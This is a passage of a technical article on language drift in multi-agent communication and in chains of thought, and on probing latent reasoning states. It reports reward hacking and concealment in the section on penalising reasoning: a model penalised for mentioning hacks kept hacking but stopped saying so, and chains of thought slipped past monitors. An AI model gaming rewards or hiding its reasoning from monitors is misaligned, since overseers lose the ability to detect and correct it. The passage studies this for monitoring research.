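The language-model term repaired much of the grammar but not all of the meaning. Models trained with it alone still swapped words occasionally, while Lee and colleagues saw no swaps with both terms. The language model also scored English from the version without pictures as slightly more plausible than English from the version with pictures, even though the former was further from the reference captions. A monitor that judged drift by fluency would therefore have ranked the two versions in the wrong order.

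Both terms raised the German score, perhaps because they kept the agents from exploring useless codes. But the researchers had to supply a language model trained on suitable text and a picture for every sentence. A language model trained on picture captions, combined with picture matching, brought the English score to 26.2, almost where it had started. Most steps of a chain of thought have no corresponding picture, although a calculation or a piece of code could sometimes play the same role.

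### True sentences with private meanings

Lazaridou and colleagues tested whether people could understand trained speakers. Their speaker described one of two cartoon scenes, and a listener had to pick it out. A listener that had trained with the speaker took the test, and so did people, who made 400 choices for each speaker. These are some of the results for pairs of similar scenes, where guessing gives 50 per cent:

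| Speaker | Success with trained partner | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from reward alone, with no English | 98% | 50% |
| Captioning model, no reward | 77% | 78% |
| Captioning model, then trained on reward | 82% | 62% |
| The same, with a penalty for leaving the original model | 79% | 69% |
| Trained on captions and reward together | 94% | 71% |
| Frozen captioning model with a trained chooser | 83% | 86% |

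The speaker that did best with its partner was useless to people. Rewarding the captioning model also made it slightly better with its partner but worse for people than it had been without reward.

The penalty in the fourth row is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. In its usual form, training maximises

reward − β Σ *p*_new(*w*) log₂[*p*_new(*w*) / *p*_old(*w*)]

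where the sum runs over possible words. Suppose the original model would have written "child" with probability 0.9 and "punk" with 0.1, and training has reversed these. The divergence is 0.1 × log₂(1/9) + 0.9 × log₂ 9, or about 2.5 bits. If the probabilities had not changed, it would be zero. The penalty makes any change of wording expensive, whether or not the change does harm.

The penalty was very good at preventing structural drift. Without it, the average log probability of a message fell from −8.6 to −442, and one message consisted mainly of the word "camping". With the penalty, the average fell only to −11.8. But people still understood speakers trained with the penalty less often than the original captioning model, and the penalty lowered success with the trained partner by three points.

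The last speaker in the table avoided the problem by keeping the captioning model unchanged. The model produced 20 candidate captions, and a separate part, the only one trained with reward, chose among them. This speaker got the best result with people. However, it could use only captions the model would have produced anyway, so it would do poorly if none of the candidates suited the task.

The researchers then removed the first two kinds of drift by giving the chooser captions that people had written about the target picture, so that every possible message was fluent and true. When reward trained only the chooser, human listeners succeeded 92 per cent of the time and the trained listener 88 per cent. When reward also changed the networks both agents used to process the pictures, the trained listener's success rate rose to 96 per cent and that of human listeners fell to 88.

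In one round the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. People could only guess, but the trained listener picked correctly. Perhaps the two agents used the sentence to mean that Mike had a yellow hat, or that one picture was darker than the other. The eight-point gap is small compared with the 48-point gap for the speaker with no English, but it still shows that agents can form private conventions using only sentences written by people.

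Training speakers with a fixed listener that had already learned from human captions usually helped. Success with people rose from 69 to 75 per cent for the speaker with the KL penalty, but fell from 71 to 68 per cent for the one trained on captions and reward together.

### Retraining a student

Iterated learning can make invented codes more regular by passing them from one generation of agents to the next. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, used the same idea to preserve a language that the agents already had. Their method repeats a cycle:

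1. The program copies the current sender, called the student, to make a teacher. The teacher and a receiver train for task success for a limited number of steps.
2. The teacher writes messages for a set of inputs.
3. The student learns to imitate those messages, again for a limited number of steps.
4. The receiver practises with the student, whose weights stay fixed while it does so. The student then becomes the starting point for the next teacher.

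A student with little time to learn should pick up the regular parts of the teacher's language before its recent oddities. The results support this, since in most cycles the student's English scored as more plausible under a language model than the English of the teacher it had imitated.

In the game with French, English and German, ordinary joint training raised the German score by 11.3 points and lowered the English score by 10.2. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 points and left the English score roughly unchanged. It mainly improved grammar. A language model assigned the English a higher probability, but the English was no easier to match with the right picture than before.

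Lu and colleagues also tried mixing training for success with training on human translations, much as Lewis and colleagues had done. With a small weight on the human examples, the German improved by 11.8 points but the English drifted. Larger weights stopped the drift and could preserve English 1.2 points better than iterated learning. But the German scores were 0.9 to 3.6 points lower than with iterated learning.

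The protection lasted only while the cycle continued. When the researchers stopped it after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and returned to ordinary training, the English score began to fall sharply while the German score kept rising. English had not become the agents' natural code for the task.

A follow-up paper, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), found that training on human examples alongside the task could collapse late on, while iterated learning left a model worse at predicting human text. The researchers combined the two methods to reduce both problems.

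| Remedy | Drift it slowed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Updates on human examples | Structural and semantic | Lower task scores when the examples count heavily; possible collapse late in training |
| Language-model or KL penalty | Mainly structural | Needs a suitable reference model; the KL penalty cost a little success with the trained partner |
| Visual grounding | Semantic, best combined with a language-model term | A picture for every sentence and a model to match them |
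| Periodic retraining of a student | Mainly structural, with no loss of meaning on the picture test | Extra training that cannot stop; a poorer fit to human text |

None of these experiments shows a remedy that eliminates pragmatic drift. A fixed listener reduced it in some cases, but a speaker can learn a fixed listener's weaknesses, as the bargaining agent did.

The translation experiments also weaken Redwood Research's argument that learning from reward is less likely to make language unreadable than learning from a gradient. The first agent in Lee and colleagues' game learned from reward, without a gradient from its partner, and its English still collapsed. Its network was tiny, with a hidden state of 256 entries, and a large language model has a much stronger tendency to write English. But the experiment shows that using words and learning from reward are not enough to keep language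 readable.

### Drift in chains of thought

The same conditions exist when a developer trains a reasoning model on correct answers. The model both writes the chain of thought and reads it back, so the way it uses words and the way it interprets them can change together. If the small experiments are a good guide, the grammar of the chain of thought should loosen and some words should gain new uses, unless the developer adds something to prevent it.

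DeepSeek's R1-Zero, from January 2025, is the clearest example. The Chinese company trained it with rewards for correct answers and a required format, without first showing it examples of good written reasoning. Its chains of thought became hard to read and mixed languages, including English and Chinese. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek began with readable examples and added a reward for consistency:

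language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

DeepSeek reported that this reward made the model slightly worse at its tasks. Lu and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they gave human translations more weight. The reward also has the same weakness as Lee and colleagues' language-model term. It checks which language a word belongs to but not what the model uses it for, so "punk" would count as English even if the model used it to mean something else.

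Something closer to semantic drift appeared in OpenAI's reasoning models. In a 2025 study of covert behaviour in these models, Bronson Schoen and colleagues, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, found chains of thought that used ordinary words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "illusions" in strange ways, sometimes several times in a row. Lee and colleagues could establish what "punk" meant because they had the French, the German and the correct English. A chain of thought has no such reference, so it is hard to tell whether an odd word has a stable private meaning or is a habit that persisted because nothing in training discouraged it.

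In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose looked for this problem in 14 models. Many of them, though not Anthropic's Claude models, wrote passages that neither people nor other models could follow, then returned to clear prose for the answer. Reasoning became less legible on harder questions. When Jose made a model answer using only the legible parts of its reasoning, accuracy fell by 53 per cent, which suggests that the illegible parts were useful. But when a model tried the same question repeatedly, its less legible attempts were no more likely to succeed. So the illegible text may help a model reach its answer without working better than ordinary English would.

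### Why most reasoning has stayed readable

Despite these cases, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that most leading reasoning models were fairly monitorable. Its 13 evaluations, run in 24 simulated settings, test whether a monitor can detect that a hint changed the model's answer, identify which method the model used, or tell whether the model cheated. Reading the chain of thought almost always worked much better than looking only at actions and answers, and models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor.

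OpenAI also followed two of its large reinforcement learning runs and found that monitorability rose in the early steps, then changed little. If drift worked as it had in the translation game, more training for success should have made the text steadily less useful. But these were only two runs, and OpenAI did not rule out a decline with much more training. It said such a decline could come from random drift in noisy training or from length limits that reward a model for writing less.

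Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, examined the early rise in two smaller models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion weights. They scored monitorability by multiplying two rates:

score = share of real cases the monitor catches × share of other cases it correctly clears

A monitor that catches 80 per cent of the cases it should flag and clears 90 per cent of those it should pass scores 0.72, the product of the two rates. In the first 300 steps of training on mathematics, the best score rose by an average of 0.11 over the starting model. By step 800 it was 0.04 below that early peak. Training on a mixture of subjects and instructions raised the score by 0.15 early on and by another 0.09 later. Training on science alone made the larger model less monitorable in some tests. More training therefore doesn't consistently raise or lower the score, and the choice of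 training problems matters a good deal.

The researchers also took models trained without instruction-following exercises and trained them on those exercises for another 600 steps. The larger model's best score was 0.64 with this extra stage and 0.54 without it. The extra stage resembles the updates on human examples in the drift experiments, though the training here still rewarded success, which depended on doing what a person had asked.

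Xiong and colleagues link the gains mainly to more predictable responses and to the models' greater attention to the question. They did not find that answers relied more on the written reasoning. Monitorability also did not reliably improve with performance.

Monitorability is different from legibility. A monitor can find "let's hack" in a page of gibberish, so OpenAI's good scores are compatible with Jose's illegible passages. Even when the reasoning is in perfect English, a monitor can miss a motive that the model left out. The scores are better evidence that warning signs remain visible than that the language has stayed the same.

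Several differences could explain why chains of thought have held up better than the English in the translation game. Language models learned from far more human text, and the same weights have to write answers that people can read. Developers also often begin by training on readable examples, as DeepSeek did for R1. But a reward for correct answers still doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is readable, so chains of thought may not stay that way. OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that monitorability had weakened, but this is a separate matter, since a model can do more reasoning without writing it down, or control what it writes, without any drift in its language.

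### A penalty on the reasoning itself

An obvious way to keep reasoning readable is to score it. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes what can happen when training scores the content of a chain of thought. In the case it reports, a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally been applied to a model's written reasoning.

The shortcuts were reward hacks, in which a model earns its reward in a way the developer did not intend, for example by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The figures come from a small training run that was not part of any production model, so they do not describe the reasoning of Gemini 4 Argon.

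During the run, the model's use of terms related to hacking fell by 61 per cent, but features associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that its reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the scoring, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to mention hacking less.

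A rough calculation shows how misleading the text had become. Suppose the number of hacks rose by 26 per cent, in line with the features of the solutions. For every 100 hacks at the start, 11 were silent and 89 open. At the end there would be 126, of which 46 were silent and 80 open. Silent hacks would have quadrupled, while a monitor's count of suspicious words would have fallen by more than half.

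This isn't language drift in any of the three senses. The model could have just left things out, without giving any word a new meaning. The reward also depended on wording, because it penalized one kind of content. A fluency measure would not have detected the change.

The episode also complicates the remedies above. A KL penalty or a consistency reward puts pressure on the chain of thought too, though neither is aimed at confessions. DeepSeek's reward doesn't penalize a model for describing a hack, as long as the description is in the right language. A human or automated judge of "good reasoning" would be riskier, because it might mark down a chain of thought in which the model admits to something bad. Readable examples at the start of training carry less of this risk, but Lu and colleagues' results suggest that their effect can wear off.

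### Drift without a human starting point

All the measures of drift depend on a human reference: a body of text, a caption, or a person in the listener's place. A latent state has such a reference only if training supplied one.

Coconut provides very little basis for measuring drift from human language, since nothing requires its latent states to represent the steps they replace. A researcher could measure how far the states move as training continues, but the distance would not show whether they had become harder to understand, because there is no human usage for them to move away from.

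SIM-CoT does provide a starting point, because its decoder learns to rebuild written steps. If a developer later trains the model on correct answers alone, the original decoder, with its weights fixed, could serve the same purpose as the human listener in Lazaridou and colleagues' test. If it no longer recovers "3 × 12 = 36" from the first state of the egg problem, the state has changed. To find out how, the developer could train a new decoder on the changed states. If the new decoder recovers the step, the information is still there in a different code, as it was when "punk" replaced "child". If it fails, the state may have lost the step, or the new decoder may not be good enough to find it.

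The full-bandwidth transformer poses a different problem because its words could remain fluent, grammatical and true while more of the reasoning moves into the vectors beside them. Measures of drift in the text would then give a reassuring result without detecting that shift. Even when agents could convey extra meaning only through their choice of sentence, "Mike has a hat" meant more to the trained listener than to a person.

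Some of the remedies could be adapted to latent states. There are no human-written vectors on which to train the equivalent of a language model, but a developer could penalise a latent state for moving away from the one an earlier version of the model would have produced. Like the KL penalty, this would preserve whatever meaning the earlier state had, but if people could not read that state, they could not read the new one either. Grounding is more promising for problems with known intermediate results. In the egg problem, training could require that a simple probe find 36 in the first state, much as Lee and colleagues required that a message match its picture.

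Retraining a student may transfer less well to reasoning in vectors. In a small game with an artificial language, Lu and colleagues had the student copy the teacher's full set of probabilities instead of the words the teacher chose. The longer the student trained this way, the more of the teacher's drift it picked up. A student that copied a vector entry by entry would likewise receive far more detail than a word contains. A developer could limit the copying, or add noise, so that the student learned only the broad pattern. That might slow further change in the vectors, but it would not give them an English meaning if they never had one.

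## Finding information in a message and showing that it is used

Even if a new decoder recovers "3 × 12 = 36" from a latent state, the model may not use that information to compute the answer. The same problem arises in signalling games. Suppose the sexton hangs the right lanterns, but the colonists can hear the boats and prepare for the right attack without looking at the belfry. A spy would find that the lanterns match both the landings and the colonists' preparations, but changing the lanterns would not affect those preparations.

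Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) named two parts of communication in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. Positive listening means that a message changes how another agent behaves. An agent can show positive signalling even when its messages don't change how any other agent behaves.

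### Measures of signalling and listening

A common measure of signalling is speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message *m* and its own next action *a*:

speaker consistency = Σ *p*(*a*, *m*) log[*p*(*a*, *m*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*m*))]

One measure scores how much an agent's messages reveal about its own actions. If the agent takes two actions equally often, the score is one bit when its messages always signal which action it will take, and zero when they are random. Another measure, context independence, checks whether the sender uses one symbol for each concept, so it penalises synonyms. Neither measure involves the receiver.

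Instantaneous coordination applies the same formula to one agent's message and the other agent's next action. Lowe and colleagues count it as a measure of listening, but it would be high for the lanterns even if the colonists ignored them, because the boats determine both the signal and the colonists' response. It can also be zero when the receiver relies on every message.

To see how, suppose a sender goes left or right with equal probability and truthfully announces which. The receiver knows which of two equally likely games it is playing. In Game 1 it earns a point for going the same way as the sender, and in Game 2 for going the opposite way:

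| Receiver's payoff | Sender goes left | Sender goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Game 1, receiver goes left** | 1 | 0 |
| **Game 1, receiver goes right** | 0 | 1 |
| **Game 2, receiver goes left** | 0 | 1 |
| **Game 2, receiver goes right** | 1 | 0 |

A receiver that understands the messages wins every time. But over the two games together, it goes left half the time whether the message is "left" or "right", so instantaneous coordination is zero.

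A causal test avoids both errors by holding the situation fixed and changing only the message. Replacing "left" with "right" makes the receiver go right instead of left in Game 1, and left instead of right in Game 2. A receiver that ignored the messages would act the same way with either message.

Lowe and colleagues call their version of this test the causal influence of communication. They use the formula above, but calculate the probabilities separately for each situation by giving the receiver every possible message, then average the results. In the example, the score is one bit in each game.

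### Informative messages that had no effect

Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on games like these, with two, four or eight actions. Both agents could see both players' payoffs, and they exchanged messages before acting at the same time. The agents did not learn to communicate when the payoffs were the same in every round. When the payoffs changed at random, the messages began to predict the senders' actions, and one agent seemed to announce its next move clearly.

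The messages had almost no effect on the receivers. Causal influence is at its minimum when changing the message does nothing. It was within 2 per cent of that minimum in 89 per cent of test games with two actions, 98 per cent with four and nearly all with eight.

The researchers then trained new agents whose messages never arrived. The program replaced each one with a random message before the other agent saw it. Speaker consistency hardly changed:

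| Training | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Messages replaced at random | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for actions and messages | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The last two rows show why. In the ordinary design, the same layers feed an action output and a message output. For the agent to choose well, those layers have to separate situations that call for different actions. The message output uses the same layers' values, so its messages reflect the agent's next action even when that output is untrained. When actions and messages came from separate networks, most of the correlation between them disappeared.

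The receivers also had little to gain from using the messages. A small network trained to predict the other agent's action did about as well when given only the payoffs as when given both the payoffs and the message.

Lowe and colleagues thought this could happen wherever actions and messages come from shared layers, though they did not claim that it happens often. Latent reasoning meets this condition because the layers that produce a latent state also do the rest of the model's computation. A state is therefore likely to carry traces of many things that the next step never uses.

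### Replacing a message

The simplest way to test whether agents use a channel is to remove it and see whether they do worse. Lowe and colleagues warn that networks often fail on unfamiliar inputs, so a blank message can cause errors even if the real messages were useless. Lazaridou and Baroni add that the channel brings extra network capacity, which may have helped the agents learn even if they communicated nothing through it. A safer test is to replace the message with another that the sender could have sent.

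In *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) studied the messages between two agents in a treasure hunt. One agent could find treasure in a set of tunnels but could not reach it. Its partner could reach the treasure but would have needed a long search to find it. The finder sent one of five symbols at every step. In a typical successful run, one symbol meant that the treasure was in the rightmost tunnel about 75 per cent of the time.

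The researchers let the game run for 100 steps, then replaced every message with that symbol. The partner then took an average of 36 steps to reach the tunnel, compared with 101 when the messages were left unchanged. In the best run, a similar replacement cut the time from 85 steps to 41. The symbol therefore directed the partner to the tunnel, consistent with its apparent meaning.

That is much stronger evidence than positive listening alone, which *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls a relatively weak demand. Any change in behaviour counts as positive listening, including a harmful one. Peters and colleagues use an even broader definition, under which an agent is listening even if it processes a message and then disregards it. A test that measures only actions would miss this.

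### Pictures of dogs and pictures of nothing

A receiver can depend on a message that does not mean what a person would expect. Bouchacourt and Baroni found this in *How agents see things* (2018), when they repeated Lazaridou and colleagues' picture game with 100 pairs of agents, each trained from different random weights. In one version, both agents saw the same two photographs. In the other, they saw different photographs of the same two kinds of object, so the sender might see one beaver and the receiver another. Lazaridou and colleagues had designed the second version to encourage messages about general concepts.

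Each agent converts an image into a vector of its own, and the entries in one agent's vectors need not correspond to those in the other's. Bouchacourt and Baroni therefore compared which images each agent treated as alike. For every pair of images, they measured how similar the two vectors were inside the sender, then did the same inside the receiver. The score is the rank correlation between the two lists:

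agreement = ρ(similarities inside the sender, similarities inside the receiver)

They also compared each agent's internal representations with the original image vectors, which came from a network trained to recognise objects. In the same-photograph version, 96 of the 100 pairs learned to communicate. In those pairs, the sender's and receiver's representations agreed almost perfectly (0.98), but each agreed much less with the original vectors (0.33). Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the original vectors but −0.27 inside the sender, while photographs of a cabin in a field and a telephone had a similarity of 0.02 in the original vectors but 0.94 inside the sender.

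Only 19 pairs succeeded with different photographs. They agreed with each other at 0.90 and with the original vectors at about 0.4.

Bouchacourt and Baroni then gave trained agents random noise instead of photographs. These are the success rates for the best pair from each version, where guessing gives 50 per cent:

| Trained on | Tested on same photographs | Tested on different photographs | Tested on noise |
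|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

Another test used the same two noise patterns but swapped which one was the target. The sender's preferred symbol changed for more than 99 per cent of pairs. This suggests that the symbols expressed comparisons between the patterns rather than naming individual ones, just as "taller" describes a person only in relation to someone else.

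If a researcher found a symbol that often went with photographs of dogs, the symbol might track some visual property those dogs happened to share, rather than mean "dog". In that case, a dictionary that translated it as "dog" would fail as soon as a different animal had that property. The agents could communicate even about the noise, which contained no dogs.

The noise test is not conclusive by itself. A network that detects dogs will also respond somewhat to noise, and two agents whose responses match could use those responses to tell noise patterns apart. In *Interpretable agent communication from scratch* (Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni, 2021), receivers chose from 128 images, so guessing would succeed 0.8 per cent of the time. A sender and receiver that saw identical photographs in training but had separate visual networks succeeded on 91 per cent of new photographs and 43 per cent of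 noise patterns, but their symbols still showed some association with kinds of object.

When the agents shared a visual network, success on noise rose to 85 per cent and the association disappeared. The researchers then randomly cropped, recoloured and blurred the training photographs, so the two agents saw different versions of each one. Success on noise fell to chance, and success on photographs fell from over 90 per cent to about 82 per cent. But the code became more readable, because many symbols now went with recognisable groups of pictures, such as birds on branches or things glowing in the dark.

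### Why arbitrary messages can win

Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, explain mathematically why the picking game does so little to encourage human concepts. Suppose the receiver sees two images, chosen independently, and knows which message the sender would use for each. It has to guess only if both images have the same message. The probability of that is

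Σ *P*(*m*)²

where *P*(*m*) is how often the sender uses message *m*. With 100 messages used equally often, the images share a message one time in 100. The receiver guesses right on half of those occasions, so it succeeds 99.5 per cent of the time.

The formula doesn't depend on which images share a message. The sender could randomly assign the same message to images of a dog, a teapot and a bridge and still get the best possible score, as long as the receiver knew the grouping. But in the reconstruction game, if the score depends on how close the rebuilt input is to the original, an optimal sender has to give similar inputs the same message.

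In practice, networks assign messages to inputs less arbitrarily than they could in theory. In an experiment with simple shapes, inputs that shared a message varied less than they would have under a random grouping, by 18 per cent in the picking game and 48 per cent in the reconstruction game.

Just as the receiver in the picking game can look at the candidates, a later step of latent reasoning can usually access the question. A latent state might work as a tag for part of the question, without describing its content.

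### How a probe can score too high

A researcher can choose a human concept and train a probe to detect it in a message, instead of guessing what the message means. In problems like the one about eggs, the researcher might check whether the first latent state contains the number of boxes multiplied by the number of eggs in each.

1. The program runs the model on thousands of problems and saves the state from each.
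2. The researcher labels each state with the correct product.
3. The probe learns to predict the label from the state, using some of the problems. The model's own weights stay fixed.
4. The researcher tests the probe on the remaining problems.

A linear probe uses weighted sums of the state's entries directly, while a larger probe first passes the state through extra layers. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) describes the basic idea of probing as simple and reviews how it can go wrong.

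A probe may detect something that often accompanies a property instead of the property itself. If most problems with a product of 36 mention three boxes, a probe for that product can score well by detecting "three". A probe meant to detect whether a model suspects a test might respond to exam-like wording. Testing a probe on cases where only one of the two is present, such as problems with three boxes and a different product, can show which one it detects.

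*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether a hidden state taken from written reasoning would help when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. To control for this, the researchers trained other probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, so they were detecting more than position.

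A probe may also compute the information it is meant to find. If a state contains 3 and 12 but not their product, a large enough probe can learn to multiply them. Its high score would then wrongly suggest that the model had done the multiplication.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict those. The random labels reflect nothing about grammar, so the probe has to memorise them. The difference between the two results is the probe's selectivity:

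selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One extra layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One extra layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes do equally well on the real task, but the one with 1,000 units can memorise almost anything, so its 97.3 per cent is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the extra layer helped, but dropout, the usual way to restrain probes, did not help reliably.

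Some researchers doubt that random labels are a fair comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always has the same label in the control task, so the task rewards pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that learned random labels with 74 per cent accuracy, although another test had suggested that it was the most selective of the methods compared. *Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends judging accuracy and complexity together, because a researcher can game either measure alone.

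### How a probe can score too low

A low probe score does not show that the information is missing. A linear probe could not reliably read shape from Code B, but a slightly larger probe could learn the rule. Information may also be spread over several latent states, so a probe given only one of them finds nothing.

A receiver's success can show that a probe has missed information in a message, since a receiver can understand a code whose individual symbols reveal little. If the receiver's later behaviour depends on information that could only have come through the message, the message must contain it.

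A researcher can try larger probes and give them more of the model's states. But larger probes are also better at computing the property themselves, so each size needs its own control. It also helps to test the probe on artificial vectors that contain the property in a scrambled form. If the probe misses the property there, its failure on real states is only weak evidence that the property is absent.

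### Removing what a probe has found

Even an accurate and selective probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models trained on tasks that required a linguistic property with models trained on tasks that did not. Probes found the property about equally well in both groups.

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests use by removing the property and watching what the model does. In the simplest case, a linear probe finds a direction *w*, of length one, along which the property varies. The program removes that part of the state *h*:

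*h*′ = *h* − (*w* · *h*)*w*

If *h* is (3, 4) and *w* is (1, 0), the new state is (0, 4). A linear probe can no longer read the property from that direction. If the model relied on the property, its behaviour should change. In the experiments, a high probe score did not mean the model used the property for its main task.

This test also needs controls. Removing any direction damages the state a little, so the researcher should compare the result with the effect of removing a random direction. If removing the direction changes nothing, a copy of the information may remain elsewhere, for instance in the question. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) notes that researchers also have to check that an intervention changes what they intended and nothing else.

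The same paper warns against treating information about the future as proof of planning. If a probe can predict later events in a story from a model's hidden state, the model may be planning those events, or the information may simply help it predict the next word.

### Four claims about a message

These claims run from weakest to strongest, although a model can use information that a simple probe cannot read. The second claim may be enough for a monitor that only raises an alarm, if the correlation still holds in the cases that matter. A monitor that explains why a model acted as it did needs the last two.

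| Claim | Evidence needed | In the egg problem |
|---|---|---|
| The information is decodable | Some probe predicts it on new cases, and controls rule out obvious correlates and memorisation | A large probe recovers 36 from the first latent state, but may have multiplied 3 by 12 itself |
| A simple probe can decode it | A linear probe also succeeds, well above its control | A weighted sum of the state's entries gives 36 |
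| The receiver uses it | Changing it, with everything else fixed, changes later behaviour more than a random change of the same size | Disturbing that part of the state changes the final answer |
| The receiver uses it as the human label suggests | Setting it to a new value has the specific effect that the label predicts, including in unfamiliar cases | Changing 36 to 48 changes the answer from 31 to 43 |

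## What probes recover from latent reasoning

Researchers have run most of these tests on real latent states, often with problems like the one about eggs. In arithmetic, the states often contain the intermediate results a person would write down, and in some experiments changing one of these results moved the answer in the expected direction. On other tasks, models often give the same answer when the states are missing.

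### Reading numbers from the states

The simplest method is the vocabulary readout, also called the logit lens. A language model chooses its next token by comparing its top hidden state with a list of vectors, one for each token in its vocabulary. Coconut's latent states are also top hidden states, so a researcher can compare them with the same vectors to see which tokens match best. The readout needs no training, so it can't have learned to do the arithmetic itself, as a large probe could.

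*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) applied the readout to Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 Small (124 million weights) and Llama 3.2 (1 billion). Each had six latent states in which to solve school maths problems from the GSM8K collection. In one problem, Carmen solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The best-matching tokens in Coconut's states included 30 (the minutes for the crosswords), then 40 (the minutes for the sudokus), then 70 (the total).

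To check this on more than a thousand problems, the researchers kept the ten best-matching tokens for each state. A program then worked backwards through a correct written solution. It looked for each step's result and, in earlier states, the numbers that produced it. It ignored operators such as + and ×, which rarely appeared.

| Problems in which the program found a full solution | Numbers in the states only | Numbers in the question also allowed |
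|---|---|---|
| Coconut on GPT-2, correct answers | 65% | 93% |
| The other three models, correct answers | 8–17% | 65–71% |
| All four models, wrong answers | – | 24–36% |
| Best of five solutions to unrelated problems | – | 2–8% |

The last row shows that the readings were specific, since the program seldom found a solution that belonged to another problem. The difference between the columns shows that most of the models stored results but not the numbers used to calculate them. In the egg problem, a state would hold 36 but not the 3 and the 12, which later steps could still read in the question.

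A monitor normally has no correct solution to search for, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tried to reconstruct the solution from the states. If their program read 36 from a state, it would look for numbers that could produce it, such as 3 × 12. It would then change the question from three boxes to four and check whether the reading became 48. On 460 problems with suitable numbers, the program found a full chain of steps for 93 per cent of the correct answers from Coconut on GPT-2 when only one of three such changes had to work, and for 67 per cent when all three had to. The rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers, which are the ones a person would most want to explain. The rate also fell by up to 49 points with Coconut on the larger Llama model.

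These changes to the question show that the state tracks a calculation, but not that the answer depends on the state. Dilgren and Wiegreffe do not claim that it does.

### Swapping one number for another

Earlier experiments on CODI, which Dilgren and Wiegreffe summarise, did change the latent states. A model with a billion weights solved three-step problems built from templates. In one, a team of 3 recruits 5 new members, then everyone on the team recruits 2 more people. The steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24. The third latent state usually held the result of the first step, and the fifth held the result of the second.

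The researchers replaced one of these states with an average taken from other problems. If those problems had the same intermediate result, accuracy did not change. If their intermediate result was different, accuracy fell, and the model gave the answer implied by the new number much more often than when a random vector replaced the state. The effect was far from complete, probably because the question still pointed to the original answer. When the researchers blurred the numbers in the question, accuracy dropped almost to zero. Restoring the original latent states raised it to about 20 per cent, compared with 55 per cent normally.

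This is the best evidence that a model uses a latent state in the way its human label suggests, and it comes from templates with exactly two intermediate results. *Latent reasoning sprint 1 tuned lens and logit lens on CODI* examined one of the same problems with a related method and also found signs of calculation at the third and fifth steps.

The pattern may not hold for longer calculations. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) gave CODI chains of arithmetic in which each step needed the previous result. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe's description of the findings, the latent states held the intermediate results of short chains but lacked the middle results of longer ones. The model also did the last step while producing its answer instead of in its latent states.

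### Comparing latent states with written steps

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, trained Coconut and CODI versions of larger models, with 3 to 8 billion weights. For 1,000 maths problems, they compared the latent states with the hidden states of a model that wrote its steps out. One of their measures, centred kernel alignment, tests whether two sets of vectors have the same arrangement:

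CKA = ‖*Z*ᵀ*C*‖² / (‖*Z*ᵀ*Z*‖ × ‖*C*ᵀ*C*‖)

*Z* has one row for each problem's latent states at a given step, *C* has the matching rows from the written reasoning, and both have their averages subtracted. The double bars denote the overall size of a table of numbers. The score is 1 if one set is a rotated and rescaled copy of the other. Like Bouchacourt and Baroni's comparison of senders and receivers, it measures whether inputs that are similar in one set are also similar in the other.

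Chang and colleagues found that latent states aligned strongly with written steps, and that a linear map could turn latent states into vectors resembling those from written steps. The vocabulary readout's top result matched the written step 38 per cent of the time. Chang and colleagues concluded that latent states are faithful, compressed versions of written steps.

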